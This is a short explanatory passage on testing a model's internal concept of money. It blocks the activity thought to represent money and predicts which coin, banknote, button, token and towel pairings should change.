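A successful intervention would change some choices and leave others unchanged. In the example of the coin, the banknote and the button, the person who judges by use pairs the coin with the banknote. Suppose a model does the same, and researchers block the part of its activity they believe represents money. If they are right, the model should now pair the coin with the button, because only roundness is left to compare. It should still leave out the towel when given the coin, the bus token and the towel, because the coin and the token are both round.
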